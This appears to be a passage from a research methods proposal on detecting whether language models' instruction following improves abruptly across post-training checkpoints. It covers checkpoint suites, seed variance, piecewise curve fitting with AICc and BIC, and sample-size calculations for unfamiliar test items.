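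Other releases follow one model through post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters whose data, code and intermediate checkpoints are public for every stage. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) also provide checkpoints from successive post-training stages. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists closely spaced checkpoints for the instruct version of OLMo 2, one every 60 steps up to step 360. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 pretraining steps of a smaller OLMo 2 model.

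No suite here has both several pretraining seeds and closely spaced checkpoints through post-training. The most practical solution is probably to remove the chosen constraint types from Olmo 3's public instruction data and post-train Delphi's repeated runs on the rest. The smaller suites need less compute, but their models might fail nearly every unfamiliar constraint both before and after training.

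The number of seeds needed depends on how much results vary between seeds. Yang and Park's 278 models differed only in their seeds and finished pretraining with losses within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on mixed problems ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 reached 0.30. At that rate, three seeds would produce at least one such model about 15% of the time and ten seeds about 43%, and it would take about 29 seeds to reach 80%.

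Evidence on how much results vary between seeds is mixed for models trained on ordinary text. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among 1.3-billion-parameter models trained from eight seeds, whereas *PolyPythias* found training largely stable, with some exceptions. The number of seeds should therefore come from a pilot study.

Marin also provides a precedent for registering predictions. It used smaller models to forecast the loss of its largest run in advance, and came within 0.2%. Performance on unfamiliar instructions is harder to forecast than loss, so for each measurement, researchers would do better to register the direction and minimum size of the change rather than an exact score.

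### Comparing a smooth curve with a piecewise one

A curve with more pieces always fits at least as well as a smoother one, because it has more parameters to adjust. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, dealt with this problem in 25,280 human learning curves from the brain-training program Lumosity. Each curve had 500 scores on one of four tasks. They described smooth learning by a power law:

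$$f(t) = u - a(t+d)^c$$

Here t is the amount of practice, u is the level that performance approaches, and a, c and d set the rate and shape of the improvement. Each piece has four parameters, and each switch between pieces adds one for its position, so a curve with k pieces has 5k − 1 parameters.

To choose between curves, they used criteria that add a penalty for parameters to the error. With p parameters, n scores, a total squared error of RSS and a noise variance of σ², two of these are, apart from a constant,

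$$\text{AICc} = \frac{RSS}{\sigma^2} + 2p + \frac{2p(p+1)}{n-p-1}, \qquad \text{BIC} = \frac{RSS}{\sigma^2} + p\ln n$$

Under both AICc and BIC, the curve with the lower value is preferred. Adding a second piece raises p from 4 to 9. With 500 scores, the two-piece curve is preferred only if it reduces RSS/σ² by more than 10.3 under AICc, or by more than 31.1 under BIC. These thresholds are 15.4 and 18.1 with 37 checkpoints, and 25.3 and 15.0 with 20.

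Donner and Hardy tested the criteria on simulated curves with a known number of pieces. AICc split too many curves and BIC split too few, so they added a check to AICc. The check extends each new piece and the one before it to the end of the curve, discards the five points that the earlier piece fits worst, and keeps the new piece only if it still improves the fit enough.

| Method | One-piece curves wrongly split | Curves with several pieces wrongly treated as one |
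|---|---|---|
| AICc | 48.4% | 5.6% |
| BIC | 0% | 47.9% |
| AICc with the extra check | 17.9% | 22.3% |

On the real data, a single power law fitted each task's average curve almost perfectly, and by every method, one piece was the best fit. Most individual curves had two or three pieces. Performance dropped immediately after 78% of the switches, but in more than 80% of cases the new piece overtook the old one within 50 exercises. Donner and Hardy take this as evidence that people had changed strategy, which is plausible, though they did not observe the strategies themselves.

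For language models, researchers should make the comparison separately for each seed and constraint type, since averaging could remove the switches. Donner and Hardy required at least 50 scores per piece, but the whole series has only 37 checkpoints, so researchers would need denser checkpoints or a shorter minimum tested on new simulations. They would also need to include a smooth S-shaped curve among the candidates, because accuracy often rises slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off. Two power laws could fit that pattern better than one even if nothing abrupt happened.

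A switch may also come from the training schedule. *How2Everything* (2026) tracked a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on a test of how-to instructions. The model scored 1.59 at the end of the main pretraining stage and 6.39 after midtraining, a shorter stage with different data. A piecewise curve would fit this jump well even though the change of data is an obvious explanation for it, so researchers should look for switches within a stage.

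### How many unfamiliar items are needed

Suppose the earlier checkpoint passes 20% of unfamiliar items and the later one is expected to pass 30%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items, which for one reply per item reduces to

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the difference to detect, here 0.10, and V is the variance of the difference in results on a single item. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

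If the checkpoints answer separate sets of items, V is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.37, and each set needs 291 items. With 100 items per set, the study would detect the improvement less than 40% of the time.

Giving both checkpoints the same items requires fewer items, because some items are hard for both. Suppose the later checkpoint newly passes 14% of the items and newly fails 4%. Then V is 0.14 + 0.04 − 0.10² = 0.17, and 134 items are enough.

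This assumes that the items are independent, which they won't be if many test the same constraint type. A model that learns to put every fifth word in French may improve on all ten prompts that ask for it. Miller found that allowing for related questions made standard errors up to three times larger. With m items per type and a correlation of ρ between their changes, the required number of items grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten items per type and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the study needs 494 items, or about 50 unfamiliar constraint types. Writing more prompts for the same few types would help much less than adding new types.

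Testing many pairs of checkpoints also produces false alarms. Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models using *evalci*, a software package for these calculations. After correcting for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer statistically significant, even with 14,042 questions. If our study made 20 comparisons and used the simplest correction, it would need almost twice as many items as it would for one comparison. Registering one main comparison in advance is better.

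Even with 494 items, a test can only show that two particular checkpoints differ. To conclude that this kind of training usually produces the improvement, researchers need to find it across training runs with different random seeds.

### What could mislead

Test items can leak into the training data. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which this happened during midtraining, and reinforcement learning with spurious rewards then worked as well as with real ones. If the training data are public, researchers can search them for the items and close variants. The search must cover midtraining, because Olmo 3's midtraining data include instructions by design, so its "base" model has already been trained on some. Writing the items after a model is finished rules out direct leaks.

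Ceiling effects can hide a change. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scores 68.1 on IFBench but 93.8 on IFEval, where a later version has little room to improve. For the same reason, the internal tests should include instructions complicated enough that probes on early checkpoints make mistakes.

A change in prompting can look like a change in the model. Ettinger and colleagues note that fixing a prompt template can improve results more than reinforcement learning does. The study should therefore give every checkpoint the same set of prompts, including a plain format and the chat format used in post-training. If the earlier checkpoint catches up with a better prompt, that is evidence for better use.

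The results can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned a Qwen model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. Internal readings moved steadily as this share rose. The answers also changed steadily with reasoning off, but with reasoning on they barely changed until 90% of the advice was harmful. A study that tested only one setting could have missed the change or misjudged when it happened.

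Finally, the five measurements overlap as evidence, because one change in a model can affect several of them. If a later model simply stops adding an introductory sentence, it may pass more unfamiliar items, agree more often across cousin prompts and have a higher D. Suppose each of the five results is three times as likely under changed representation as under better use. Together they would favour changed representation by 243 to 1 if they were independent, but by only 3 to 1 if they all had the same cause. Researchers can use the control runs to see which results tend to change together, and count those as one result.

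### Results that would count against each explanation

A substantial gain on withheld constraint types, in most seeds and without leaked items, would count against wider coverage as the main cause. The evidence against it would be stronger if the gain extended to randomly generated rules. If the gain were limited to familiar types and similar ones, wider coverage would still be a good explanation, but better use of narrow encodings would also remain possible.

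Better use is the hardest explanation to refute, because the earlier checkpoint may encode the instructions in a form the researchers failed to find. They should list the layers, combinations of layers and interventions they will test in advance, and first confirm that these methods work on instructions the earlier checkpoint already follows. Better use becomes unlikely if the same methods cannot make that checkpoint follow the withheld types of instruction, but giving it the later checkpoint's representation does. Training the earlier checkpoint to imitate the later one's outputs on the same text must also have much less effect. Otherwise, the extra training might explain the gain.

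It would count against the changed-representation explanation if the later checkpoint followed unfamiliar instructions just as well after the researchers replaced its encoding with the earlier checkpoint's. The later checkpoint's success would then depend on how it uses the encoding. It would also weaken the explanation if the later checkpoint did not improve on withheld instruction types, provided the items were not too hard for either checkpoint and lay within the domain registered for the new encoding.
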